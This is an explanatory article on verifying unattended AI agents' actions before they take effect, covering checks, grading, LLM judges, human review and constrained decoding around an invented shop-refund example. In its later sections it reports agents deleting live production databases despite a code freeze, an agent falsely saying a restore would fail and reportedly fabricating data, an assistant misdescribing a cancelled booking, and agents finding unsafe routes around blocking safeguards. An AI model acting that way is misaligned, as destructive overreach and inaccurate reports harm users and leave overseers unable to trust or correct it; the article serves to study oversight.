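# Verifying an AI agent's outputs before they take effect

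## What is checked, what is graded, and when

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and the software that runs them, so that it can carry out a task over several steps. Agents edit program code, sort email and answer customers. An agent works unattended when no person approves each action before it takes effect. An action takes effect when it changes something outside the agent, such as a customer record, a file, a bank balance or an inbox. Verifying an unattended agent means finding out whether its output is right while there is still time to stop it. Software testing was developed for programs that give the same output for the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents often give different outputs for the same input. A mistake in an early step can also affect many later steps before anyone sees it.

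Outsiders can't easily establish how often agents run unattended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a partial count in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on a sample of 998,481 individual actions that its customers' agents requested. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though not necessarily by approving the action. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions one at a time, and Anthropic could not see the rest of its customers' systems, where a person may well have been reviewing the results.

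### From text to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. If it writes that it is refunding a customer, no money moves unless other software reads that text as an instruction and carries it out.

Take a support agent at an online shop. The shop, the agent and all its tickets are invented. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and answers them, and it may issue refunds of up to $100 unattended. Anything larger goes to a member of staff. (The set-up is an ordinary one: OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's GPT models, lists refunds for a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do.) A customer writes that she ordered two lamps and that one of them arrived with a cracked base. What happens next follows a loop that OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describe in nearly the same way:

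1. The shop's software sends the model the ticket and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that a request to the tool must have.
2. The model replies with a tool call. This is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields, in this case the order look-up and the order number.
3. The shop's software reads the call, runs the look-up and gets the order record.
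4. The software sends the whole exchange back to the model with the record attached. The record shows two lamps at $42 each. The model now replies with a second tool call, for a refund of $42 on that order.
5. The software runs the refund tool, the payment provider moves $42, and the loop goes on until the model sends a reply with no tool call in it.

Until the end of step 4, the refund is a short string of characters in the memory of the shop's own computer. The shop can still read it, test it, hold it for a person to review, or discard it. The shop can act on a particular refund before it takes effect only between receiving the call and running the tool. OpenAI warns that one reply may contain several calls, so any test at this point has to cover each of them.

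The gap doesn't exist for every tool. Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's software sees any record of it. That is acceptable to a shop for a web search but would be bad for refunds. The shop can avoid the problem with refunds because the refund tool is its own code.

### Checks and grades

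Suppose that in step 4 the model writes $84 instead of $42, refunding both lamps when only one is broken. The incorrect refund still passes every check, because the amount is within the $100 limit set in the shop's software, the order exists and belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, and she did pay $84 for it.

Each of those tests is a check, which tests one stated condition on one output. Code can usually run a check in a fraction of a second, and anyone who runs it on the same data will get the same answer. A grade is a judgement of whether the output was right for the task, all things considered. A check is enough to establish that the amount is at most $100, but deciding whether the shop owed this customer this refund requires a grade. That grade depends on whether the base really is cracked, what the shop's policy is on partial damage, and whether a colleague already promised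 her a replacement by phone. Some of those facts may not be in any of the shop's databases, which is one reason a grade seldom arrives in time.

More checks can catch more mistakes. The shop could require a refund to match the price of the items the customer complained about, which would catch the $84 mistake. But something would then have to work out which items she meant from a ticket written in her own words. That takes judgement, which can be wrong just as the agent's was.

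A correct output can also fail a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide by Anthropic engineers, describes a case from τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In a flight-booking task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. The engineers considered its solution better for the user than the one the test expected, but an airline might prefer the expected one, since the loophole was in its policy. A grade therefore depends on someone having decided what the task is meant to achieve and for whom.

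### Trial, transcript, outcome, grader

Because live grades are scarce, much of the grading happens in advance, on test cases. Most of the terms for this come from the same guide. A trial is one run of the agent on one test case, and testers run several trials of each case because the agent may do something different each time. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A grader is the code, person or other language model that gives the grade. It grades against the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real result for that case.

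The most important distinction is between the transcript and the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". That sentence is part of the transcript. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, so verifying it requires checking the database.

Something similar seems to have happened to a real passenger in the summer of 2026. She asked Delta Air Lines' AI assistant, which can alter bookings, to cancel the first leg of a round trip and keep the flight home. It replied that the flight home "remains booked", but the refund record she posted lists both flights, with all 32,400 of her air miles returned, according to *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The account is one customer's. The post suggests that the assistant described what she had asked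 for without verifying what the reservation system had done, but this is its author's guess. Whatever the cause, the reply conflicts with the refund record. A grader that read only the conversation would have found a polite and correct answer to her request, and would have had to look up the booking to discover that the flight home was gone.

An illustrative test case in Anthropic's guide, about a refund for a frustrated customer, also shows how checks can combine into a grade. One grader examines the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of at most 100, and sent a confirmation. A second checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. A language model assesses whether the replies show empathy, give a clear explanation, and agree with the policy the agent looked up. The conversation can last at most ten turns.

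No grader in that list tests whether the company owed the customer the money. Whoever wrote the test case had already decided that by making a processed refund the expected result. Test cases are convenient because the person who writes the problem also supplies the correct answer. The ticket about the lamp comes from a customer, so there is no expected result to check the agent's decision against.

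### Four moments to look

The shop can check its agent's output before release, just before an action runs, during a limited release, and afterwards. It can prevent less at each successive stage.

Before release, the agent works on test cases. No customer takes part and no money moves, so the shop can hold back an entire version without affecting anyone but its own developers. The main danger, which Anthropic names, is false confidence when the test cases don't resemble real use. Huo and colleagues advise running complete tasks in a staging environment, a copy of the live system kept for testing, and checking the files and database records there as well as the final message. These tests measure the agent's overall success rate. If it handles 97 of 100 test tickets correctly, the shop still doesn't know whether it will handle the lamp ticket correctly.

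A pre-action check happens after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. This is the last point at which stopping a wrong refund costs nothing, and the only one of the four at which the shop can stop this refund while letting the others through. But the check stops only what it covers, and it usually examines one action at a time. Three $40 refunds to the same customer all pass a limit of $100 per refund, even though they total $120. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, makes the general point that a check at this stage can handle steps the agent improvises but can't verify actions the agent hasn't yet generated.

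The survey also describes a stronger method, which is to check a whole plan before its first action. The support agent has no complete plan at the start, because it decides on its second step only after reading the order record. Fifteen of the 38 studies work on complete plans, against eight that work action by action, and most of the fifteen need a workflow that somebody has fixed in advance. The research therefore appears to concentrate on the methods that an agent like this one is least able to use. The counts are approximate, since a repeat of the search found ten eligible papers that the first one had missed.

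In a limited release, which engineers call a canary release, a new version gets a small share of the live work before it gets the rest. Say the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and the new version gets 4% of them wrong. It will make about 40 wrong refunds in the first week if it handles every ticket, but only about two if it handles a twentieth of them. The limited release prevents the other 38 only if somebody notices those two before the share goes up. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, regular reading of sampled transcripts by people who know the business, and a way for users to report odd behaviour. Delta seems to have released its assistant in stages. View from the Wing reported that it had reached 5% of the airline's app users by June, with a move to 100% planned for the following month. A step that large leaves little chance to learn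 from the small share unless faults show up quickly.

Once the action has taken effect, the shop can no longer prevent it, though it can sometimes undo it. It can pay a customer whom it gave too little. Getting $42 back from one who received too much is harder, and the shop can't unsend the message telling her about it. It can prevent the next case by withdrawing the version or turning the ticket into a test case. Anthropic describes monitoring of live systems as reactive for this reason. In its guide, it says that such monitoring provides ground truth on how agents perform, but also that it lacks ground truth for grading. Both can be true, because the shop can confirm from the log that $84 went out but not that $84 was the right amount.

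Checking afterwards also depends on something drawing a person's attention to the fault. A wrong action that raises no error is a silent failure, and the $84 refund would be one. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant agent system for eight weeks and documented 22 incidents, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single parts of a program) and 827 other checks. At least 28 times in those incidents, the error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on. Wu's definition of silence is slightly broader than a wrong action with no error message, and we can't tell from one system how common the pattern is. But an operator who plans to catch mistakes afterwards needs a reason to think they will be noticed, and in this case having a large number of tests was not enough reason.

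The shop starts by understanding why no grade is available when the agent acts, because that determines how much it must rely on checks. It then sets up those checks, first on the form of the output and then on the proposed action. Next, it builds test cases and graders, works out how many trials it needs for a meaningful pass rate, and repeats the tests after every change to find regressions, which are tasks the agent used to do correctly and no longer does. The shop can then run recorded tickets from real customers through a new version with the refund tool disconnected, and it continues grading live work after release. It needs those results before it can say which actions the agent may take unattended and whether $100 was a sensible limit.

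## Why an unattended agent's output cannot be graded as it is produced

The shop's software holds the $84 refund in memory before it pays, so in principle it could find out first whether $84 is right. In practice it usually can't. The argument for that has five parts:

1. Live work comes with no reference answer.
2. The event that would settle the grade often happens later.
3. A substitute grader costs time and money on every action and makes errors of its own.
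4. People can't review every action of a fast agent.
5. Waiting for the result isn't safe, because some effects are permanent and some failures raise no error.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Cost matters little for most agents, and some work, mainly programming, can often be graded well in time.

### No answer to compare with

To test ordinary software, a tester writes down the expected output and compares the real output with it. Engineers call the source of the expected answer a test oracle. Oracles for agents are hard to write even in a laboratory. Huo and colleagues point out that one request can have several acceptable answers, and which are acceptable may depend on who is asking. The customer with the cracked lamp might be well served by a $42 refund, a replacement lamp, or the full $84 if she wanted a matching pair and sends both back. A test with "$42" as its only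 expected answer would reject the other two even when they were acceptable.

Almost by definition, live tickets don't even have a stored answer, because a shop with a table of correct refunds would pay from the table and wouldn't need the agent. Some jobs are exceptions because a second record exists for another reason. If an agent enters payments in the shop's accounts, the shop can compare the entries with its bank statement. But a match only shows that the two records agree, and a payment the shop should never have made would also match.

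Test writers can also avoid tasks that have no agreed answer. Anthropic advises them to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to rework any that fall short. Customers' tickets can't be reworked this way, and on some of them two experienced members of staff would disagree about the refund, perhaps because the shop has never decided what it owes for partial damage. A better grader wouldn't help with those tickets, because they have no settled answer.

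### Results that come late or never

Later events provide a rough grade for many actions, such as a failed build, a customer complaint, or a chargeback, in which a cardholder's bank reverses a payment. A failed build may show up within minutes, but a chargeback may take months.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Most of the agents in the interviews had no fast automatic signal of whether their work was right. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment, learns about mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

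Late results also reveal some errors more often than others. A customer who should have received $42 and got nothing will probably write again, but one who received $84 has no reason to. If the shop relied on complaints alone, it would conclude that its agent errs only by paying too little, and correcting for that would increase the overpayments.

Blocking a refund doesn't show the shop whether the block was right either, because customers with valid claims will complain, and so will those who aren't owed a refund but hope to get one. The shop can still use results that arrive late to improve the next version of the agent.

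### A second model as grader

Without ground truth, the shop could ask another large language model (LLM) to read the ticket, the order record and the proposed refund, and judge whether the refund is right. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. It is common. Of the 31 teams with deployed agents that answered Pan and colleagues' question about evaluation, 52% used an LLM judge.

Most of these teams can tolerate the extra time and money. In the same survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so one more model call would fit. Teams in the interviews considered the cost of running even expensive models negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the models save. Delay is a serious obstacle for a smaller group, such as voice agents that must answer at conversational speed, and only five of the 20 teams needed real-time responses.

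The grader's errors are a bigger problem. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an ordinary model judge scores a fixed packet of material and can't fetch the evidence that would decide the case. If the packet contains the ticket and the order but the customer's photograph is in another mailbox, the judge has to guess.

One remedy is to give the judge tools, so that it can look things up before it gives a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an older paper with the same main title, compared judges with and without tools against a consensus of human evaluators, on software-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. In one comparison, on the OpenHands coding agent, the judge without tools deviated from the human consensus by 31.24% and the judge with tools by as little as 0.27%. That is a favourable case, and the models are two years old, so the figures are weak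 evidence about today's judges. But the gap arose because a judge that can open the files has less to guess about, and that is still true.

In the lamp case, a judge with tools could check only what is in the shop's records. It could find the photograph, but not a colleague's unrecorded promise of a replacement. The judge would also be an agent, taking several steps to grade each step of the first agent. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread an ambiguous ticket in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the refund is right.

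The 2024 paper also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead. Another coding agent, MetaGPT, met so few of its requirements that "not met" was nearly always the correct verdict. This made it easy for the plain judge to agree with the human evaluators, which it did on 84.15% of the requirements. An agent good enough to deploy is mostly right, and if 99% of its actions are correct, a grader that approves everything is 99% accurate but misses every error.

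### What a flag is worth

Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong. A live model grader catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the right ones. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

The grader flags 90 of the 100 wrong actions and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The other 10 wrong actions pass.

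In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the grader catches, and *f* the share of right actions that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *c* at 90% and *f* at 5% throughout, the result depends heavily on how good the agent is:

| Wrong actions in 10,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Wrong actions that pass |
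|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 1 |

As the agent improves, real flags nearly disappear while the number of false flags hardly changes. When 1% of actions are wrong, the grader would have to cut the share of correct actions it mistakenly flags from 5% to about 0.9% for half its flags to be real.

This grader would still be useful. Of the 9,415 actions it lets through, 10 are wrong, an error rate of about 0.1%, compared with 1% for the agent alone. If staff are available to review the flags, they only have to check 585 actions.

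With nobody available to review flagged actions, the software has to either block them or run them. If it blocks all 585, it refuses 495 correct actions to stop 90 wrong ones. If it runs them all, grading them has achieved nothing. A flagged refund has about a 15% chance of being wrong, up from 1% before the flag, which is useful to know but far from enough to establish that the refund is wrong.

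The more actions a task takes, the more likely a false flag is to interrupt it. If a task takes ten actions, all correct, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that the task finishes without a flag is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The grader would therefore interrupt about four in ten of these correct tasks.

The shop can measure the 90% and the 5% only on actions whose correct grade it already knows, so it must calibrate a live grader on test cases before anyone can tell how far to trust its flags. The figures may shift when real tickets differ from the test cases.

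### People as graders

At three minutes each, the 585 flags would take one person about 29 hours to review. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 500 hours, so if the agent produced them in a week, the shop would need about fourteen full-time reviewers. Only one action in 100 would need to be stopped, and it is hard to keep reading closely for long when so few do. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) calls human evaluation of each intermediate step impractical at scale. Fourteen reviewers might also cost the shop more than the agent saves.

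Human review is nevertheless the most common way of evaluating deployed agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey of 31 teams, which allowed more than one answer, 74% had people validating outputs, 52% used model judges, and 42% used rules written in code. People can keep up because the agents take few steps on their own. Of the deployed agents, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than five. One agent described in the interviews only recommends actions, and engineers carry them out.

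The survey mostly describes agents that don't work unattended for long, which is consistent with the claim that people can't review a fast agent but doesn't prove it. The 74% also includes experts who validate outputs during development, so it doesn't measure how many teams approve each live action. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through Berkeley events and professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, and practice may well have changed since.

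A person watching an agent may not be able to stop it. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Adevărul's *Confesiunea unui agent AI, după ce a șters toată baza de date*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's, reports that Crane said he was following the agent's actions in real time. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that there was no confirmation prompt and no restriction on what the agent's access token could do.

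### Permanent effects and silent failures

Late grades matter more because the shop can't reverse every mistake. The PocketOS deletion was partly reversible at best. Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and were deleted with it. The company was left with a copy about three months old and began rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that the company recovered its data two days later, while Adevărul and The Indian Express describe a partial restoration with large gaps. Either way, customers arrived to collect cars from some rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and restoring the database afterwards wouldn't have helped those customers.

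An earlier deletion shows why an operator can't grade an agent's work by asking the agent what happened. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told him that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried it himself and recovered the data. Lemkin also says that the agent fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

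Stopping either deletion would not have required subtle judgement. A rule against the agent writing to the live database during a freeze would have prevented Lemkin's. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing similar safeguards: automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These cases are evidence that some mistakes are hard to reverse and that an agent's own report may be wrong, but they don't show that the operators needed a live grader.

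Both owners at least discovered the damage. A silent failure may do less harm at first but last much longer. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a file by line number. The agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52, but the file has shifted by one line since the agent read it, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines. The agent reports success. There is no error message, so repair methods that depend on one never run. Later steps build on the damaged file, and by the time something visibly breaks, someone has to work back through those steps to find the cause.

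### Where live grading does work

Grading an output is often much easier than producing it, though the argument so far assumes the two are about equally hard. A computer can take a long time to find the two prime factors of a large number, but it can multiply them to confirm the answer in an instant. Anthropic mentions BrowseComp, a test of web research whose questions are hard to solve but easy to verify. Similarly, when an agent searches eight calendars for a free hour, code can quickly confirm that everyone is free at the time the agent chose.

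For tasks like these, the shop can grade the output almost as it is produced. But BrowseComp's questions were written to have answers that are easy to check, and customers don't write tickets that way. To verify the $42 refund, a grader has to do the same work the agent did, which means reading the ticket, working out which lamp is broken, looking up the price and applying the policy.

Programming is the most important exception. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case in which compilers and test suites provide fast verification. There is usually time to check a change, because it affects nobody until someone puts it into the live system. Some of the teams the researchers interviewed run an agent's changes through rule-based checks in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before they go further. Such an agent can run unattended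 for hours, and its operator can still examine the result before it takes effect.

The exception has limits even within programming. A test passes if it doesn't cover the part of the file that the agent damaged, as Althoubi notes. A new feature needs new tests, and if the agent writes those too, they can contain the same misunderstanding of the request as the feature. Coding agents can also run commands on live systems, which test suites don't normally examine. Such commands caused the damage by the coding agents at PocketOS and Replit.

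A third objection is that even if nobody can grade everything, people could grade only the dangerous actions. This greatly narrows the claim. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents looked irreversible. At that rate, about 80 of every 10,000 actions can't be undone, and one person could read all 80 in four hours. Some teams already send only part of the output to people, though they select it by confidence rather than by danger. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a model judge also used human review, and some judges scored their confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-scoring cases and a random sample of the rest.

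The plan depends on recognising a dangerous action before it runs. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A filter that relied on the agent's own description would probably have allowed the deletion, while one that stopped every deletion would have caught it. Small refunds that add up would get past either filter, because none looks dangerous on its own.

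Stopping a dangerous action also doesn't get the task done. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of simulated customer-service work in which safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than one in twenty tasks both correctly and safely. This is a single study, and the survey calls for independent replication. A simpler problem with the plan is that an action that waits for a person is no longer unattended.

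Even allowing for these objections, the claim covers a lot of ordinary office work. It holds where the right answer depends on judgement or on facts outside the operator's records, the action takes effect at once, and nothing marks it as dangerous. Customer support, personnel administration and compliance often fit this description. Pan and colleagues found that teams in these areas depend on expertise that simple rules can't capture.

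### An error rate instead of a verdict

Most of these difficulties go away before release, because the test cases come with answers and a grader can take hours. From these tests, the shop can estimate how often the agent is wrong across many cases, but not whether its output on the next ticket is right.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test tickets and the agent gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Suppose also that 900 of the tickets were simple, with 9 errors among them, and the other 100 concerned partial damage, with 21 errors. The lamp ticket also concerns partial damage, so 21% is a better estimate than 3% of the chance that its refund is wrong. A narrower group might have a different rate again. Even the best choice of group gives only a rate, which doesn't show whether the lamp refund itself is right.

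The 3% also applies only to the version of the agent that the shop tested, and only if the live tickets resemble the test tickets in ways that affect the error rate. If a supplier starts shipping lamps in thinner boxes, partial damage becomes more common and the overall error rate rises, though nobody has changed the agent.

A rate is still enough for some decisions. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a week, it can expect about 30 wrong ones, which at an average of $40 each would cost it $1,200. Having a person review every refund for three minutes would take 50 hours and cost $1,500 at $30 an hour, and the reviewer would miss some errors too. On these invented figures, the shop does better to let the agent run and accept the losses, even though it won't know which refunds were wrong.

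The calculation works because the losses are separate and limited to $100 each. PocketOS couldn't have done the same calculation for an agent that could delete the database together with its backups, because even a very low error rate wouldn't have limited the loss from a single error.

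## Checking structured output

The shop's limit of $100 per refund works only if software can find the amount in what the model wrote and compare it with 100. Software can't reliably do that with a sentence like "give her back the price of one lamp". Developers therefore have the model write its tool calls as structured output, usually in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. For the lamp with the cracked base, the refund call might be:

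```
{
  "order": 3107,
  "item": "lamp",
  "quantity": 1,
  "unit_price": 42,
  "reason": "arrived damaged",
  "amount": 42
}
```

### Four layers of checks

Each layer of checks needs the result of the one before it, so the shop runs them in this order:

1. Parse. A parser reads the text as JSON and fails if, say, the closing bracket is missing. This text parses, so the software now has six fields to work with.
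2. Schema. A validator compares the fields with the schema. In the shop's schema, all six fields are compulsory, the quantity is a whole number of at least 1, the amount is a number from 0.01 to 100, and the reason comes from a fixed list. The object passes. It would fail if the amount were the text "42 dollars".
3. Rules across fields. The amount has to equal the quantity times the unit price, and 1 × 42 is 42. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, can't express that multiplication, so the shop writes the rule in ordinary code.
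4. Comparison with records. Order 3107 exists, it belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, and it lists lamps at $42. (Whether a colleague refunded the same lamp a minute ago is a question for a check on the live system just before payment.)

A trivial failure at the first layer can make every output unusable. In a test from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), the open model Gemma wrapped every JSON answer to a set of school arithmetic problems in markdown fences, the marks that set off code in a document. A strict parser rejected all of them, although 88.4% of the answers were correct.

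A second customer, with order 3112, writes that her cat knocked her new lamp off a table and cracked the base, and she asks whether the shop sells spare bases. The agent responds with a refund call identical to the one above except for the order number. The call parses, and every field has the right type. One lamp at $42 comes to $42. The order is hers and includes a lamp at that price. The call passes all four layers, and the shop pays $42 it didn't owe, because its policy covers damage in transit but not accidents like this one.

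This is a valid but wrong output, which satisfies its schema but has the wrong content. Only the reason field is false, and the only evidence of that is in the customer's words.

### When a check fails

When an object fails a check, the software can prompt the model to try again, block the action, or pass the ticket to a person.

Modular's *structured outputs*, a handbook page for developers, describes the usual retry loop. When an output fails validation, the software sends the model details of the error and validates the new output, repeating until one passes or the attempts reach a limit. Each retry adds time and the cost of another model call.

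If one output in ten is malformed and attempts fail independently, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in 1,000 times. But failures often aren't independent. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran small models repeatedly with different amounts of randomness and found that the same failures recurred. Gemma put code fences around its output every time, a mistake that can be fixed with a line of code that strips them.

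An error message can also do harm. Suppose the object has a quantity of 1, a unit price of 42 and an amount of 84. The model can satisfy the message "amount must equal quantity times unit price" by changing the amount to 42 or the quantity to 2. If it changes the quantity, the retry has turned a mistake that the software caught into one that it can't catch. Similarly, if the model asks for $142 and the message gives the maximum as 100, it may simply write 100, when the ticket should have gone to a member of staff. A cautious policy for the shop would be:

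| What failed | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Missing bracket | Retries up to twice with the error message, then passes the ticket to a person |
| Schema, wrong form | Amount written as text | The same |
| Schema, over the limit | Amount of $142 | Passes the ticket to a person without a retry |
| Rule across fields | $84 for one $42 lamp | Passes the ticket to a person without a retry |
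| Records | Order belongs to another customer | Refuses and alerts a person |

The alert in the last row matters because otherwise the customer waits for an answer and nobody at the shop knows.

None of this helps with the cat's lamp, because the loop starts only when a check fails, and no check failed. Retries can also add a few valid but wrong refunds. Suppose that of 100 outputs, 85 are right, 5 are valid but wrong, and 10 are malformed. If the software retries those 10 until they are valid, and they turn out right or wrong in the same proportion as the other 90, about 9.4 will be right and 0.6 wrong, which raises the number of wrong refunds the shop pays from 5 to about 5.6.

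### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output instead of repairing it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities before the choice:

1. Before the model starts writing, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text the schema allows.
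2. At each step, the software works out from the grammar and the text so far which tokens could come next in a valid output.
3. It masks all the others, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest by dividing each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from this new distribution, adds it to the text, and returns to step 2.

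If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *v*, and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step, the new probability is *p*(*v*) / *Z*.

Suppose the model is about to write the refund amount. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "42", 0.20 to "84", 0.15 to a quotation mark and 0.05 to a dollar sign. The schema requires a number, so the software masks the quotation mark and the dollar sign, leaving a total of 0.80. Dividing by that total raises the probability of "42" from 0.60 to 0.75 and that of "84" from 0.20 to 0.25. The mask rules out two kinds of malformed refund, but it makes the wrong amount more likely as well as the right one.

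### How a mask changes the answer

Masking has a less obvious effect over several steps. Suppose a model starts its output with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). Without masking, it reaches a valid ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. It therefore produces a valid output starting with A 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1) and one starting with B 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so A's share of the valid outputs is 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%.

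A mask allows both A and B at the first step because each can lead to a valid ending. The model still picks A 60% of the time. The mask then blocks every invalid ending, so 60% of the finished outputs start with A.

| Method | Valid, starts with A | Valid, starts with B | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Fresh attempts until one is valid | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Mask | 60% | 40% | 0% |

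*GrammarRL* (2026) explains that the mask depends on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with 17 valid strings that a model is equally likely to write. Only one, 00000, starts with 0, and masking produces it half the time instead of one time in 17. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), an exact method would weight each token by the probability of reaching a valid ending from it, but *GrammarRL* describes this as impractical in general. Retrying from scratch until the output is valid does produce valid outputs in the right proportions, with an average of 2.4 attempts per valid output in the A and B example.

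This may seem to conflict with a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026). *Constrained Decoding* shows that masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided that the prompt, the format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the mask allows that answer. At every step, masking divides the probability of the correct token by *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens. *Z* is at most 1, so the probability of the whole correct answer rises or stays the same.

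The A and B example follows this rule. If B is correct, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, but it also raises the probability of A, which in this case is valid but wrong, from 6% to 60%. Without the mask, 58% of the model's outputs are invalid, and a parser would catch them. With the mask, nearly all of that 58% becomes valid but wrong. The mask slightly improves the score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. But a shop that pays out on every valid object would make ten times as many wrong payments with the mask as it would by leaving the mask off and discarding invalid objects.

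The shop's schema should also allow every correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues improved results by up to 17.4% by building known facts into the schema, for example that the answer to a word puzzle has exactly four letters. This is safe because it rules out only wrong answers. But some correct refunds are larger than $100, so if the shop builds its limit into the mask, a model that would have written 142 has to write something else, perhaps 14 or 100. The software then receives a wrong amount that fits the schema, when it should have received a ticket to pass on. The limit is more useful as a check on the finished output. For the same reason, a schema that the model must fill in for every ticket needs a way to record that no refund is due.

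### What the experiments found

Masking did especially well in Chavan's experiment, which tested five open models on 14 tasks, such as reading receipts and calling functions. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). Without masking, 78.6% to 100% of outputs satisfied the schema, depending on the model, and masking brought every model to 100%. It often improved the content too. For example, two models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and masking forced them to write the correct numbers instead.

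Other errors remained. One task needed two calls, a web search and then an email. The smallest model made only the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, one task changes a model's validity by seven points, so the types of error are more informative than the percentages.

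In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that masking can cause errors in content that a model gets right without it. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar objects, once with only an instruction to write JSON and once with a mask as well. Every object in both runs satisfied the schema, but executable accuracy was 91.5% without the mask and 48.0% with it. Executable accuracy is the share of objects with the right tool, date, time, duration, attendee and topic.

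In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced a masked output with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar would have accepted it, because the schema required only that the duration be a whole number of at least 1. Of the 104 failures with the mask, 102 were wrong only in the duration. A maximum of 120 minutes would have ruled out 180 but still allowed other wrong durations, such as 60.

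Masking alone doesn't easily explain a drop that large. If a model's output is already valid at every step, the mask removes almost nothing, so by Nguyen and colleagues' result almost nothing should change. The grammar may have been stricter than the validator that scored the objects, for instance about spaces or field order, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray found that another small model's accuracy changed when a different engine (the software that runs the model) enforced the same schema. The calendar result comes from one small model on one task, so it shows that a perfect validity score can hide a serious fault, but not how often that happens.

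Ray also tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on a wider set of puzzles. Masking raised the share of outputs that were valid from 61.5% to 100%, and the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. The largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with the mask because it wrote such poor JSON without it.

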